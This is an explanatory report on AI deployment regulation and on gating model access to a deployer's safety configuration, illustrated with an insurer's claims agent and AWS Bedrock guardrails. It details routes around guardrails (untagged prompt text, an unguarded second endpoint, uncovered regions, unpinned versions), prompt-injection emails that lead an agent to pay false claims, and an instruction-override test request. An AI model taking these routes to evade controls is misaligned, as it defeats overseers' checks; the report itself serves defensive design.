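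The replacement, SB 26-189, covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It gives consumers disclosures, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a right to correct their data, and human review. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) describes this as a move away from broad governance and impact assessments. Deployers must also keep records, and a summary on the news site Particle.news gives the retention period as three years.

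The law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, could delay it.

Colorado has moved most of the deployer's work from before launch to after a decision. If the insurer's agent refused a claim and the law covered that refusal, the customer could get an explanation and request a human review. These rights may help her more than an impact assessment she would never read. They don't help when the agent pays a false claim, because the recipient won't request a review. The insurer must tell people about the tool before using it, but doesn't have to decide how much the tool can do alone.

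Narrower local rules survive, such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a bias audit before an employer uses certain hiring tools.

### Laws aimed at developers

Most recent laws on powerful AI focus on the companies that train the models. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that those developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report before releasing a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

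New York's RAISE Act, which starts in January 2027, takes a similar approach but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers.

SB 53 comes closest to addressing the insurer's settings where it requires developers to publish a report with each new model, stating its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A developer could comply by telling customers to supervise agents that handle money, and wouldn't have to check whether the insurer had done so.

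These laws also target far larger harms than the claims agent is likely to cause. According to CSIS, all the current American bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage. If an agent paid out $2 million in false claims overnight, the loss would be disastrous for a small insurer but far below the $1 billion threshold.

It makes sense to start with developers because few companies train models this large, so regulators can find them easily, and a flaw in one model can affect thousands of deployers. California's SB 1047, the predecessor of SB 53, would also have placed obligations on companies that rent out computing power, and would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS notes that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave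 out the shutdown requirement.

On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced plans for a similar law covering frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties: maintain security controls, manage serious risks, undergo independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce them. The government has not published a draft law or a start date. The law firm notes that the duties are not directed at organisations that only use AI.

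Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, suggests that businesses consider restricting what AI systems are permitted to do and having a way to suspend them. A forced-choice rule would require businesses to make these decisions, but under the frontier laws they can ignore the suggestion.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union has also legislated for secure defaults, the main alternative to forced choice. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must sell these products in a secure-by-default configuration and let customers reset them to their original state. Automatic security updates, where suitable, must be on from the start, with an easy way to opt out.

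CISA recommends this kind of safe default. The manufacturer must keep technical documents for at least ten years to show how the product meets the requirements, but these documents don't cover what each customer later changed.

In the one exception that bears on forced choice, the Act lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree on a configuration other than the secure default for a tailor-made product. A large insurer that commissioned its own claims software could therefore negotiate the settings, and the two companies would presumably record their agreement. A small insurer buying a standard product would get the secure default.

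The Act would help the insurer only in some cases. It covers products and the remote services they need to work, but it mostly excludes models that developers offer purely as online services. If the insurer bought a finished agent to install on its own computers, the manufacturer would have to consider attacks such as hidden instructions in emails. But if the insurer's engineers built the agent themselves through an API, there might be no manufacturer with that duty.

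The Act is also about cybersecurity. A manufacturer could reasonably conclude that a secure default includes a filter for malicious instructions. The Act is harder to read as limiting honest but mistaken payments, so the payment limit would remain the insurer's responsibility.

### The laws compared

| Law or policy | Who decides | What they decide | What they record | Who checks | Is access refused without it? |
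|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (December 2027, or August 2028 for systems in products) | Any deployer of a high-risk system | Who oversees the system, within the provider's instructions | System logs, for at least six months | National regulators | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (December 2027) | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | How they will use the system, oversee it and respond to harm | An impact assessment in six parts | The regulator receives the results but need not approve them | No; use without an assessment is unlawful, but the supplier need not check |
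| M-25-21 (in force) | US federal agencies | Whether to accept the risk of a high-impact use | Tests, an impact assessment and a signature | An independent reviewer inside the agency; OMB can ask for reports | No; the agency must stop the use itself |
| Canada's directive (in force) | Federal departments | Answers to the questionnaire; the score sets the minimum protections | The published assessment | Peer reviewers from level 2; senior approval from level 3 | Not by the supplier; the department may not start production |
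| Colorado SB 26-189 (January 2027, unless delayed) | Deployers whose tools influence important decisions | How to give notice, explanations and human review | Compliance records | The state | No |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Frontier developers | How to manage catastrophic risks from their models | Safety frameworks and incident reports | State authorities; independent auditors in Illinois from 2028 | No customer choice is required |
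| Australia's plan (no draft law yet) | Frontier developers | How to manage serious risks from their models | Safety frameworks and incident reports | A proposed new regulator | No customer choice is proposed |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (December 2027) | Manufacturers | The secure default configuration | Technical documents about the product | National regulators | No; the product works with its default settings |

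## How can access be made to depend on the choice?

Since March 2025, administrators on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, have been able to name a set of filters and have Bedrock refuse any model request that doesn't use them. But the administrator works for the customer and can leave this requirement off. A forced-choice rule would require the supplier to block each customer's access until that customer had chosen a safety configuration.

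### The gate in four steps

The gate relies on a credential, the secret key or token that software sends with each request to identify the customer. A supplier could tie the insurer's credential to its safety configuration as follows.

1. The insurer submits its configuration. Someone there enters the payment limit, the filters, the websites the agent may visit and the other compulsory settings, and the supplier saves them as a numbered version.
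2. The supplier's software checks the configuration. It rejects the form if a compulsory setting is blank or below the floor, for example if the insurer has turned off the payment log.
3. The supplier issues a credential for that version, covering one model, one list of tools and one group of settings.
4. The supplier compares every request with the saved version. A request that doesn't match gets an error instead of an answer.

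The check in step 2 is mechanical. Software can confirm that the insurer has entered a payment limit of $50,000 and that the floor allows it, but it can't detect that someone has probably typed two zeros too many, given that the insurer's average claim is $300.

Step 4 deals with later changes. If an engineer gives the agent a new tool that edits customers' bank details, the credential won't cover that tool, so the agent's next request will fail until someone at the insurer submits a new version. From the start, the engineers would also need a separate credential for testing with dummy claims.

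### An access policy for the claims agent

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells access through Bedrock to its own models and those of other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. A guardrail on Bedrock is a named set of filters that the customer puts together. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* lists six kinds of protection, including filters for harmful content, personal information and prompt injection (text written to override the model's instructions), and a check that answers agree with the source material.

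At first, engineers decided for each request whether to use a guardrail. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a way to require one through an access policy, the file that sets out what each person or program in a company may do. The insurer's policy could include this statement, in which the account number and the guardrail's name are invented:

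```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1::foundation-model/*",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock:InvokeModel",
    "bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream"
  ],
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier":
        "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111122223333:guardrail/claims:3"
    }
  }
}
```

The "Effect" line makes AWS refuse any request that fits the rest of the statement, whatever other permissions the sender has. "Resource" sets which models the statement covers. The asterisk means all of them, and "us-east-1" is the AWS region, a group of data centres in Virginia. "Action" lists two types of request, one that returns the model's answer all at once and one that returns it piece by piece as the model writes it.

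The condition limits the refusal to requests that don't specify the guardrail it names. The long identifier gives the region, the insurer's account number, the guardrail's name ("claims") and its version (3). AWS also refuses a request that specifies no guardrail, because it doesn't match the identifier.

This statement only denies access. The agent also needs two statements from AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, one that allows it to call models and one that allows it to apply the guardrail.

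たかくに (Takakuni, 2025), an engineer at the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, tested this two days after the announcement. Takakuni wrote a policy requiring a particular guardrail, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet why the sky is blue. AWS denied access when the request left out the guardrail, and the model answered when the request included it. When Takakuni added a banned word, the guardrail blocked the question.

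A rule that tied access to a recorded choice would have to require the version number at the end of the identifier, because a numbered version can't change after the customer creates it. If the insurer's engineers weaken the filters, they produce version 4, and the policy blocks requests that use it until an administrator edits the policy. But AWS also lets an administrator leave out the number, which makes the policy require the editable draft, or write an asterisk to accept any version. In either case, an engineer who can edit the guardrail can weaken it without causing requests to be blocked.

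### Covering a whole company

An access policy of this kind has to cover every person and program that might call a model, and a large insurer may have dozens of AWS accounts for its departments. AWS made a broader control generally available in April 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, an administrator can choose a guardrail for one account or a whole organisation, and Bedrock applies it to each model request.

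With this newer method, Bedrock adds the guardrail automatically, so engineers don't have to name it. *Enforcing AI Governance Across AWS Organizations*, by the cloud security company Sonrai Security, gives an example. The organisation's guardrail blocked a request for the model to forget its instructions and supply a recipe for blueberry pie, even though the request didn't mention a guardrail.

An organisation-wide guardrail sets a minimum level of protection. If the insurer's head office sets one guardrail, a department sets another and the claims team's software specifies a third, all three apply. Where they overlap, the strictest setting takes effect, as AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) explains. The claims team can therefore add protections but can't remove head office's.

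So only head office makes a choice, and everyone else has to follow it. That suits a filter against hidden instructions better than one for personal information, because the claims team handles addresses all day and the marketing team may not.

The level at which the insurer sets the guardrail also affects who can undo it. Sonrai notes that anyone in an account with the right permission can replace or delete that account's guardrail setting. To undo the organisation's setting, they would need access to the management account, which is much harder to get. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies* adds that the management account can delegate control of that setting to another administrator.

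### Gaps in coverage

Bedrock lets programmers put tags around the parts of a prompt that the guardrail should check. When AWS introduced the required guardrail in 2025, it warned that a user could leave harmful text outside the tags, and the guardrail would skip it. The guardrail would still check the model's answer. At the insurer, an engineer could tag the claims handler's question but not the customer's email, where a hidden instruction would be.

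Administrators can now tell Bedrock to ignore the tags and check everything. But in its January 2026 instructions, written while the feature was in preview, AWS told administrators to set the tags to "ignore" and then gave a sample policy that set them to "honor". Anyone who copied the sample would have left the gap open. AWS has since changed the format, and Bedrock now checks everything unless the administrator specifies otherwise.

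Some requests don't pass through the gate. Bedrock has two endpoints, the network addresses to which software sends its requests. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommends the first, bedrock-runtime, for new applications and lists guardrails as available only there. The second, bedrock-mantle, has some models that the first lacks. It also offers web search and other tools that run on Amazon's servers, which someone building an agent might want. If an administrator required a guardrail on the first endpoint but forgot the second, users could avoid the guardrail by sending requests to the second.

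Software could also avoid the filters by sending a request to a region where the insurer hasn't created its guardrail, since each region needs its own. Sonrai's solution is to block Bedrock in all uncovered regions. When its engineer did this for a test account and then sent a request to a Canadian region, AWS refused it.

The 2025 version also broke some of Amazon's own services. A ready-made Bedrock agent makes several model requests in the background, some without a guardrail, and the access policy blocked those. AWS advised customers to use a separate set of permissions, without the guardrail requirement, for such services. That fixes the error, but an engineer in a hurry might use those permissions for other work.

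### When the gate breaks

A gate that blocks anything it doesn't recognise will also block legitimate work if it is set up wrongly. AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns that an incorrect or malformed guardrail identifier "will cause all Amazon Bedrock API calls across the target organization to fail". If an administrator at the insurer mistyped one character of the identifier in a company-wide policy, the claims agent and every other program in the company that used Bedrock would stop.

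The April 2026 announcement gives a slightly different account, in which a wrong identifier both cuts off access to the models and leaves the safeguards unenforced. Both could be true, since a guardrail that Bedrock can't find won't filter anything. But an administrator would want to test this before assuming that a broken policy always blocks requests.

AWS's *Using resource-based policies for guardrails* explains that AWS denies requests from software without permission to apply the required guardrail, even if the identifier is correct. AWS recommends attaching a new policy to a few accounts first and checking which settings apply to them.

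The same risk affects how a regulator should design a forced-choice rule. If every deployer had to use one official configuration, a mistake in it could stop all of them at once. If each deployer had its own configuration, the insurer's typing error would stop only the insurer. The supplier could also keep the last valid version in use while someone corrects the new one, so that a failed update wouldn't interrupt claims.

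### What a passed check proves

A request that gets through the gate had the required guardrail attached, but that guardrail may be almost useless. The one in Takakuni's test checked for a single made-up word, "damenaword", and AWS enforced it as strictly as it would have enforced a good one. That was sensible for a demonstration, but a deployer could use an equally weak one in a real deployment.

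Outside audits can have the same limitation. The monitoring company Datadog sells a check, described in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*, that fails an access policy if it lets software call models without requiring a guardrail. The check tests only whether the policy requires a guardrail, so a policy would pass even if its guardrail blocked only one harmless word.

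Even a well-built guardrail lets some harmful content through. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) advertises that the filters block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content (text and images), so even by the seller's own best figure, at least 12% is not blocked.

A regulator also can't use the present system to set a minimum. A Bedrock guardrail can't be shared outside the customer's organisation, so neither a government nor a developer such as Anthropic could write one and have AWS apply it to the insurer. To create a forced choice, Amazon would have to refuse requests from any business customer that had no required guardrail, and add its own check that the guardrail met the minimum. The first change looks technically modest because Bedrock already performs the comparison, but the second is harder because somebody has to decide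 what the minimum should be.

Amazon would have little commercial reason to do either. It has been removing steps that slow customers down. Customers sometimes had to accept a licence agreement to get approval to use another company's model on Bedrock, but according to the AWS security blog, this now happens automatically. A company that wants its lawyers to read the terms first can still have an administrator restrict which models its people may use.

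### Checking payments as well as text

All of this concerns the text that goes into and comes out of a model, whereas the insurer's main worry is the payment tool.

In June 2026 Amazon added guardrails to a gateway between an agent and its tools. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes a policy that controls which actions an agent may take, and guardrails that inspect what each tool receives and returns. The checks run outside the agent's code, so an agent tricked by a claimant's email can't switch them off by rewriting its instructions.

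Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* describes how the gateway intercepts the agent's request and the guardrail returns scores between 0 and 1. The policy compares each score with a threshold and allows or denies the request. If the insurer set the threshold for prompt injection at 0.6, a request that scored 0.8 would not reach the payment tool. Somebody has to choose that threshold, though, and 0.99 would presumably let nearly everything through while still counting as a setting.

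The gateway helps only if the agent has to go through it to make a payment. If the agent's software also holds the password for the insurer's bank account, it can send a payment directly. The insurer should therefore keep the password where only the payment tool can use it, and let the agent reach that tool only through the gateway. An access gate for the model can't check this arrangement, because it has no information about the insurer's connection to its bank.

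### Other gatekeepers

A developer that runs its own interface can refuse a request as quickly as Amazon can. It sees the prompts, the model's answers and the description of each tool the agent may call. If the insurer added a payment tool, the developer could notice the new description and ask for a new configuration. It can already limit access by customer, as OpenAI does with Daybreak. But the code that makes the payment runs on the insurer's computers, so the developer can't confirm that the approval step described in the configuration exists.

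Developers also lose this position when they sell through a cloud company. For OpenAI models on Bedrock, according to OpenAI's *Responses API support on Amazon Bedrock*, requests don't pass through OpenAI's own interface, and customers manage access through their AWS accounts. A rule that bound only developers would miss those customers. It would be better to place the duty on whichever company answers the request, and to make the developer supply the list of settings that its model needs. (For an open-weight model on the insurer's own servers, no outside company answers the request.)

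Cloud companies have a second advantage, because many deployers who rent a model from them also run their agents on the same cloud. A cloud company that hosts both the model and the tool gateway can compare the insurer's choices with what the agent tries to do. Microsoft is in a similar position on Azure, where it already reviews requests to turn off the main filters.

Large customers could act as gatekeepers through their purchasing rules. If the insurer handled claims for a state agency, the agency could refuse to sign the contract until it had seen the payment limit, the name of the person who chose it, and perhaps a demonstration. A buyer may understand the work better than a cloud company does, and can reject a configuration that is complete but foolish. However, it usually checks only once, before signing. If the insurer raised the limit a month later, the agency might not find out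 until renewal unless the contract required notice.

Liability insurance is another possible check. The insurer in this example would itself buy cover from another company, the underwriter, against harm its agent might cause. The underwriter could refuse cover, or charge more, if the insurer hadn't recorded its settings. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) calls insurance the most powerful way to enforce AI safety and predicts that uncertified systems would become commercially unusable because nobody would insure them.

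That seems too optimistic. The proposal gives no example of an underwriter that has imposed such a condition on AI, and it acknowledges that the market for AI insurance has struggled for lack of a standard measure of risk. An underwriter also can't stop the agent from running. It can only refuse cover and leave the deployer to bear any loss, which a big company may accept. The pressure could be much stronger on a small deployer whose clients demand proof of cover.

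### A state licence

Daniel Djan Saparning, an AI engineer, wants governments to license each use of an AI system, much as aviation authorities certify that an aircraft is fit to fly. He would describe each deployment by its model, data, permitted actions, human involvement, shutdown controls and intended use. These cover much of what the insurer would put in a safety configuration. The licence would apply to a particular kind of work in a particular place, so permission to sort claims in France wouldn't cover paying them in Texas.

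Each deployment would get scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), externality (its effects on outsiders), control and auditability. Every score would have to reach a threshold set for that place and kind of work. If the claims agent scored well on everything except control, because staff had no reliable way to stop it, the insurer would have to fix that before getting a licence. For work that affects safety, such as medical care, the lower end of each score's margin of error would also have to reach the threshold.

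An approved deployment would receive a signed, machine-readable certificate stating what the system may do, any conditions, which version of the rules applied and when the licence expires. The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence turned out to be wrong, or the system changed beyond what the licence allowed. Underwriters and buyers could look up the certificate's current status.

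The scoring needs more work before anyone could use it. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, yet a deployment needs a high risk score to pass. Taken literally, this means more dangerous systems would qualify more easily. He presumably means a safety score, but he doesn't say so. The externality score has the same fault.

The formula also does not match its explanation, under which each score must reach its own threshold. The formula requires the lowest of the five scores to reach every threshold. Suppose an authority required 60 for risk and 90 for control, and a system scored 70 and 95. It would pass both tests as he describes them but fail the formula, because its lowest score, 70, is below 90.

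A more basic difficulty is that an audit can be false when it is filed. Saparning would store every document with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. This would expose an audit that someone altered later, but an audit that was false from the start would still match its hash. His argument that hashes would expose fake audits therefore covers only the first kind, and catching the second requires an inspector who tests the system.

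He reports no working version and no trial. Under his timetable, underwriters would adopt the scheme in 2026 and 2027 and governments would write it into law by 2029, which looks ambitious for a proposal at this stage. The scheme also goes further than a forced choice, because a licensing body decides whether the insurer may run the agent at all. A state could use the certificate without the scores and issue one automatically when a deployer files a complete configuration.

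Neither kind of certificate would block access by itself. The cloud company or developer would have to check for one and refuse requests when it was missing or out of date, so even a state licence would rely on a company to enforce it.

| Gatekeeper | What it can refuse | What it can see | What happens when settings change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, through its own interface | Any request to its model | Prompts, answers and descriptions of tools | It can refuse the next request that doesn't match |
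| Cloud company | Requests to models it hosts, and tool calls through its gateway | The same, plus tool calls that use the gateway | It can refuse the next request or tool call |
| Customer's own administrator, as on Bedrock today | Requests from the company's own accounts | The company's settings and logs | A fixed version stays in force until the administrator changes it |
| Buyer | The contract | Documents and any demonstration it asks for | It may not find out until renewal |
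| Underwriter | Cover, or payment after a loss | The application, and more after a loss | The deployer may lose cover, but the agent keeps running |
| State licensing body | The licence | The evidence the deployer submits | It can revoke the licence, but a supplier has to act on that |

### Proving which settings are running

A gatekeeper that can't see the insurer's computers needs another way to check that the agent runs with the settings on file. A signed configuration is a partial solution. The supplier calculates a hash of the settings file and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has altered it. If an engineer changed the payment limit from $1,000 to $10,000, the hash would change and the signature would no longer match.

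Digital signatures are an old, reliable technology that phones use to reject tampered software updates and browsers use to check websites. But a signature shows only which file somebody approved, so the insurer could keep the signed file in a folder and run the agent from a different file.

Hardware attestation is meant to close that gap. A protected chip, or a protected part of the processor, calculates a hash of the software as the machine loads it and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. For the insurer, a separate payment service might send the agent's machine a random number before releasing the password for live payments. The chip returns a signed message containing that number and the hash of the software and settings now loaded. The service compares the hash with the approved one and releases the password only if they match. The random number stops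 the machine from replaying an old message from when its settings were correct.

Chip makers and cloud companies already sell machines that can prove which ordinary software they are running. Proving an AI agent's safety settings this way is much less developed, and there seems to be no common standard for it yet. An AI claims agent is spread over several computers, with the model at a developer or cloud company, the agent's software somewhere else and the payment system at a bank. A proof from one machine doesn't cover the others. If the agent reads its payment limit from a database, someone could raise the limit after the check without changing the software that the chip measured.

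Updates also complicate the proof, because any change to the measured files, even a routine security fix, produces a new hash. If the proof covers all the software, the insurer may need fresh approval every week, and people will soon approve updates without checking them. If it covers only the settings file, most updates need no new approval, but a programmer could change the software so that it ignores the file. Researchers have also broken the protection on some of these chips, often with physical access to the computer, which a deployer has if it owns the computer.

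The insurer could enforce the payment limit more simply by asking its bank to hold any payment above $1,000 until a named employee approves it. The limit would then apply whatever settings the agent was running, and nobody would need to inspect the agent to confirm this. The address filter has no outside enforcer like the bank, so a supplier would still have to run the filter itself or find a way to check that the insurer does.

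## What should the record contain, and what weight would it carry in court?

A signed settings file can prove that someone at the insurer approved a payment limit of $1,000, but not why she chose that figure, what she knew about the risks, or which version of the model she had tested. A configuration record should include these details because most people will read it after something has gone wrong. In court, the record could help or hurt the insurer, and neither the European nor the Californian law described below grants immunity for keeping one.

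### The record, field by field

The insurer's record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The supplier's version dated 14 September 2026, with prompt file 12 and version 3 of the "claims" guardrail |
| Purpose | Pay or refer emailed travel and home claims. The agent may not refuse a claim or handle injuries. |
| Settings | Approval for any payment above $1,000. At most $200,000 a day without approval. Tools: claims inbox, policy database, letters and payments. Websites: none. Filter for hidden instructions: on. Filter for personal information: medium. The fraud team reads the payment log weekly. The duty manager can cut off the payment tool. |
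| Options rejected | Approval above $500; approval above $5,000; the strict filter for personal information |
| Reasons | About 60 claims a day exceed $1,000, and one handler can check that many. A $500 limit would need a second handler. A $5,000 limit would leave 40 large payments a day unchecked. The strict filter held back 40 of 500 test letters. |
| Tests | 2,000 old claims with dummy payments: 9 overpaid by more than $100. 100 emails with hidden instructions: 3 paid, all below $1,000. 500 letters: 2 gave another customer's address on medium, none on strict. |
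| Not tested | Claims written in languages other than English |
| Decision-maker | Ruth Adeyemi, claims director |
| Date | 2 November 2026 |
| Events that force a fresh choice | A new model version, tool or type of claim; a change to the prompt or a filter; losses above $25,000 in a month; 12 months since the last choice |

The list should include settings that are easy to overlook, such as a limit on total daily payments. A limit of $1,000 per payment doesn't stop an agent from paying 500 false claims of $900 each, a total of $450,000. The daily limit would stop the loss at $200,000. If the form had no box for a daily limit, the insurer might not notice that it needed to set one.

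The record should give reasons that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose an insurer sets a limit of $1,000 because one handler can check every claim above it. If the number of those claims doubles and one handler can no longer check them all, anyone reading the record can see that the limit needs another look. A reason such as "The limit suits our appetite for risk" would never need correcting, so it wouldn't help the next claims director judge whether the limit still makes sense. The record should also list the rejected options so that she can see what the insurer has already considered.

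The record may need to name more than one person. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models should allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code is for developers, but the insurer could divide its work similarly. Adeyemi would own the decision, the board would oversee it, the fraud team would monitor payments, and internal auditors would check that everyone else had done their part. Under the code, developers should also give these people enough staff, money and information. If the insurer didn't do the same, it could name Adeyemi as the decision's owner when she had never seen the test results.

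### Versions and tests

Small changes to a system can alter its results without changing its overall accuracy. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) compared eight configurations of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on sorting 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Some configurations, for instance, left out the worked examples in the prompt or asked the model to reason before answering.

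Accuracy against human-assigned labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3% across configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the configuration. Two versions of the claims agent could likewise make the same number of mistakes, but on different customers' claims.

The amount of human review varied far more. Yorke applied a hypothetical rule that sent an answer to a person if its score was below 0.99. The score was based on the probabilities the model gave to the possible topics. The rule flagged 36.0% of answers under the standard configuration but 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step. At 1,000 claims a day, that would mean 360 reviews compared with 9. The software sometimes took the score before the model reached its final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer. A record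 stating only that "staff review any claim scoring below 0.99" would have been accurate for both configurations, so the insurer needs to record the prompt and how its software calculates the score, as well as the threshold.

The record should also include what the insurer left out of its tests. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the standard configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no label had changed. An insurer could raise its reported accuracy the same way by dropping ambiguous claims.

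The study's software requested the model by a general name, which a supplier can redirect to a newer version, instead of a dated name that stays fixed. Yorke repeated the standard configuration five times in September 2026, after the main experiment in April. Pairs of these repeat runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels, while the other configurations had differed from the standard one on 5.0% to 11.6%. Some of that gap may reflect changes in the model between April and September. The raw outputs from April were also lost with the cloud environment that stored them, so the insurer should keep its record outside the system it describes.

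Despite this, the British government's template for transparency records lets public bodies leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, according to Yorke. This may be because a buyer can't record a version that its supplier won't disclose. Under a forced-choice rule, the access gate could fill in the version automatically, because the company that answers the request knows which model it is running.

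Yorke tested one model on one task, so the exact percentages won't apply to insurance claims. The paper proposes a short assurance record with many of the fields above, including a statement of what nobody has tested, but Yorke didn't try the record out.

### The choice and the log

An investigator needs both the configuration record, which describes what the insurer decided before launch, and a run-time log, which describes what the agent did afterwards. The AI Act requires some deployers to keep run-time logs.

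In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) built a log for small language models that answer questions from a set of documents. Their system makes up to four safety decisions about each request: whether to accept it, how to handle it, whether the documents contain enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. For each decision, the log records its type, the governing policy, the evidence consulted and the outcome. The deployer sets the policies in advance in a separate configuration file.

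The log includes decisions to allow something as well as decisions to block it. The insurer would need the record of what was allowed, because if the agent pays a false claim, every check has let that claim through.

An entry in the insurer's log might show that at 2.14 a.m. the agent paid $640 on a travel claim, without approval, under version 3 of the settings. The version number links the payment to the settings the insurer had chosen. Version 3 required approval for payments above $1,000, so an unapproved payment of $4,000 would mean the software had failed. If the agent paid a false claim of $900 without approval, the limit worked as intended, and an investigator would look at why the insurer chose it.

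Zhou and colleagues also found that a list of active checks can be misleading. In one experiment, they left the final check on but stopped passing it the evidence gathered earlier, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A configuration record would have listed "final check: on" in both cases, so it should also state what information each check receives.

### Did the decision-maker understand it?

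A chatbot could fill in every field of the record in a minute, including a plausible reason for the payment limit. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that it no longer is when staff are short of time and AI can write a coherent document for them.

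They propose assessing the decision-maker as well as the document. The decision-maker would write a Personal Understanding Statement, in which she claims that "my understanding is sufficient to make decision D" and gives evidence that she understands the argument that the system is safe, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why she framed the decision as she did. For each, she has to show that she can explain it, reason about it, predict what would happen, challenge it and revise her view. She also lists what she doesn't understand and says whether it matters.

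That makes 20 combinations, which seems excessive for a payment limit. A colleague who hadn't worked on the agent could instead ask Adeyemi a few questions and attach her answers to the record. One question could be what happens if an email falsely claims that a manager has approved a $900 payment. The agent may well pay it, because nobody reviews payments of that size. The colleague could also ask what would make her lower the limit and, before she sees the test results, how many of the 100 emails with hidden instructions would get the agent to pay. If she guesses none and the answer is three, the record should show what she changed or why she went ahead anyway.

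No one yet knows whether such an assessment leads to better decisions. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They devised tests for the decision-maker but haven't tried them on anyone. Decision-makers could also rehearse their answers, and a small deployer may have nobody qualified to judge the answers.

Adeyemi can't be expected to understand everything about the model. Barrett and colleagues note that developers don't currently give customers a safety case for the model, though customers would benefit from one and could build it into their own. She will have to rely on the developer for some things, and her record should identify what they are.

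### Who may read it?

Publishing the full record would be a mistake. A fraudster who knew that the insurer pays claims of up to $1,000 without approval would ask for $990. The test results would help him even more, because they show that hidden instructions sometimes work. The prompt and the filter settings may also be trade secrets that took the insurer months to develop.

The supplier needs the settings' values because its access gate compares each request with them. It has less need for the reasons for them or the rejected options, which the insurer might reasonably want to withhold from a supplier that also sells to its competitors. However, a supplier that sees only the values may not notice that a limit makes no sense for the agent's work.

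An auditor needs to see the whole record and a sample of the logs, under a duty of confidentiality. Without these, it can check only that the fields are filled in. A regulator could ask for the record after an incident, and for a random sample of records in other years so that deployers would know theirs might be checked. Collecting every record in one government database would be riskier, because anyone who broke into it would get a list of weaknesses at thousands of companies.

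The public could get a page describing what the agent does, when a person reviews its work and how to complain. Yorke notes that British transparency records name an accountable role instead of an individual. That is sensible for a published page, because angry customers could reach the claims director's office without finding her home. The full record should still contain her name so that an investigator knows whom to interview.

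The remaining readers are people who sue the insurer. Courts can show them confidential material without publishing it. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), Germany's new Product Liability Act allows a court to have an independent expert examine secret evidence, which the other parties may see only through their lawyers. The procedure comes from patent disputes and could cover source code or training data, so it could presumably protect a prompt or a filter threshold too.

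### Evidence of care, or of a known risk

Suppose the agent sends a letter that gives one customer's address to another, and the first customer sues the insurer for negligence. She has to show that the insurer failed to take reasonable care. The insurer can use the record as evidence that it tested two filter settings on 500 letters, compared the results and had a senior person decide. Without a record, it would have to rely on what its staff remembered.

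The same page helps the customer because it shows that the insurer knew the medium setting had disclosed two addresses in testing and the strict setting none, and that it chose medium to save staff time. She no longer has to prove that the insurer could have foreseen the leak.

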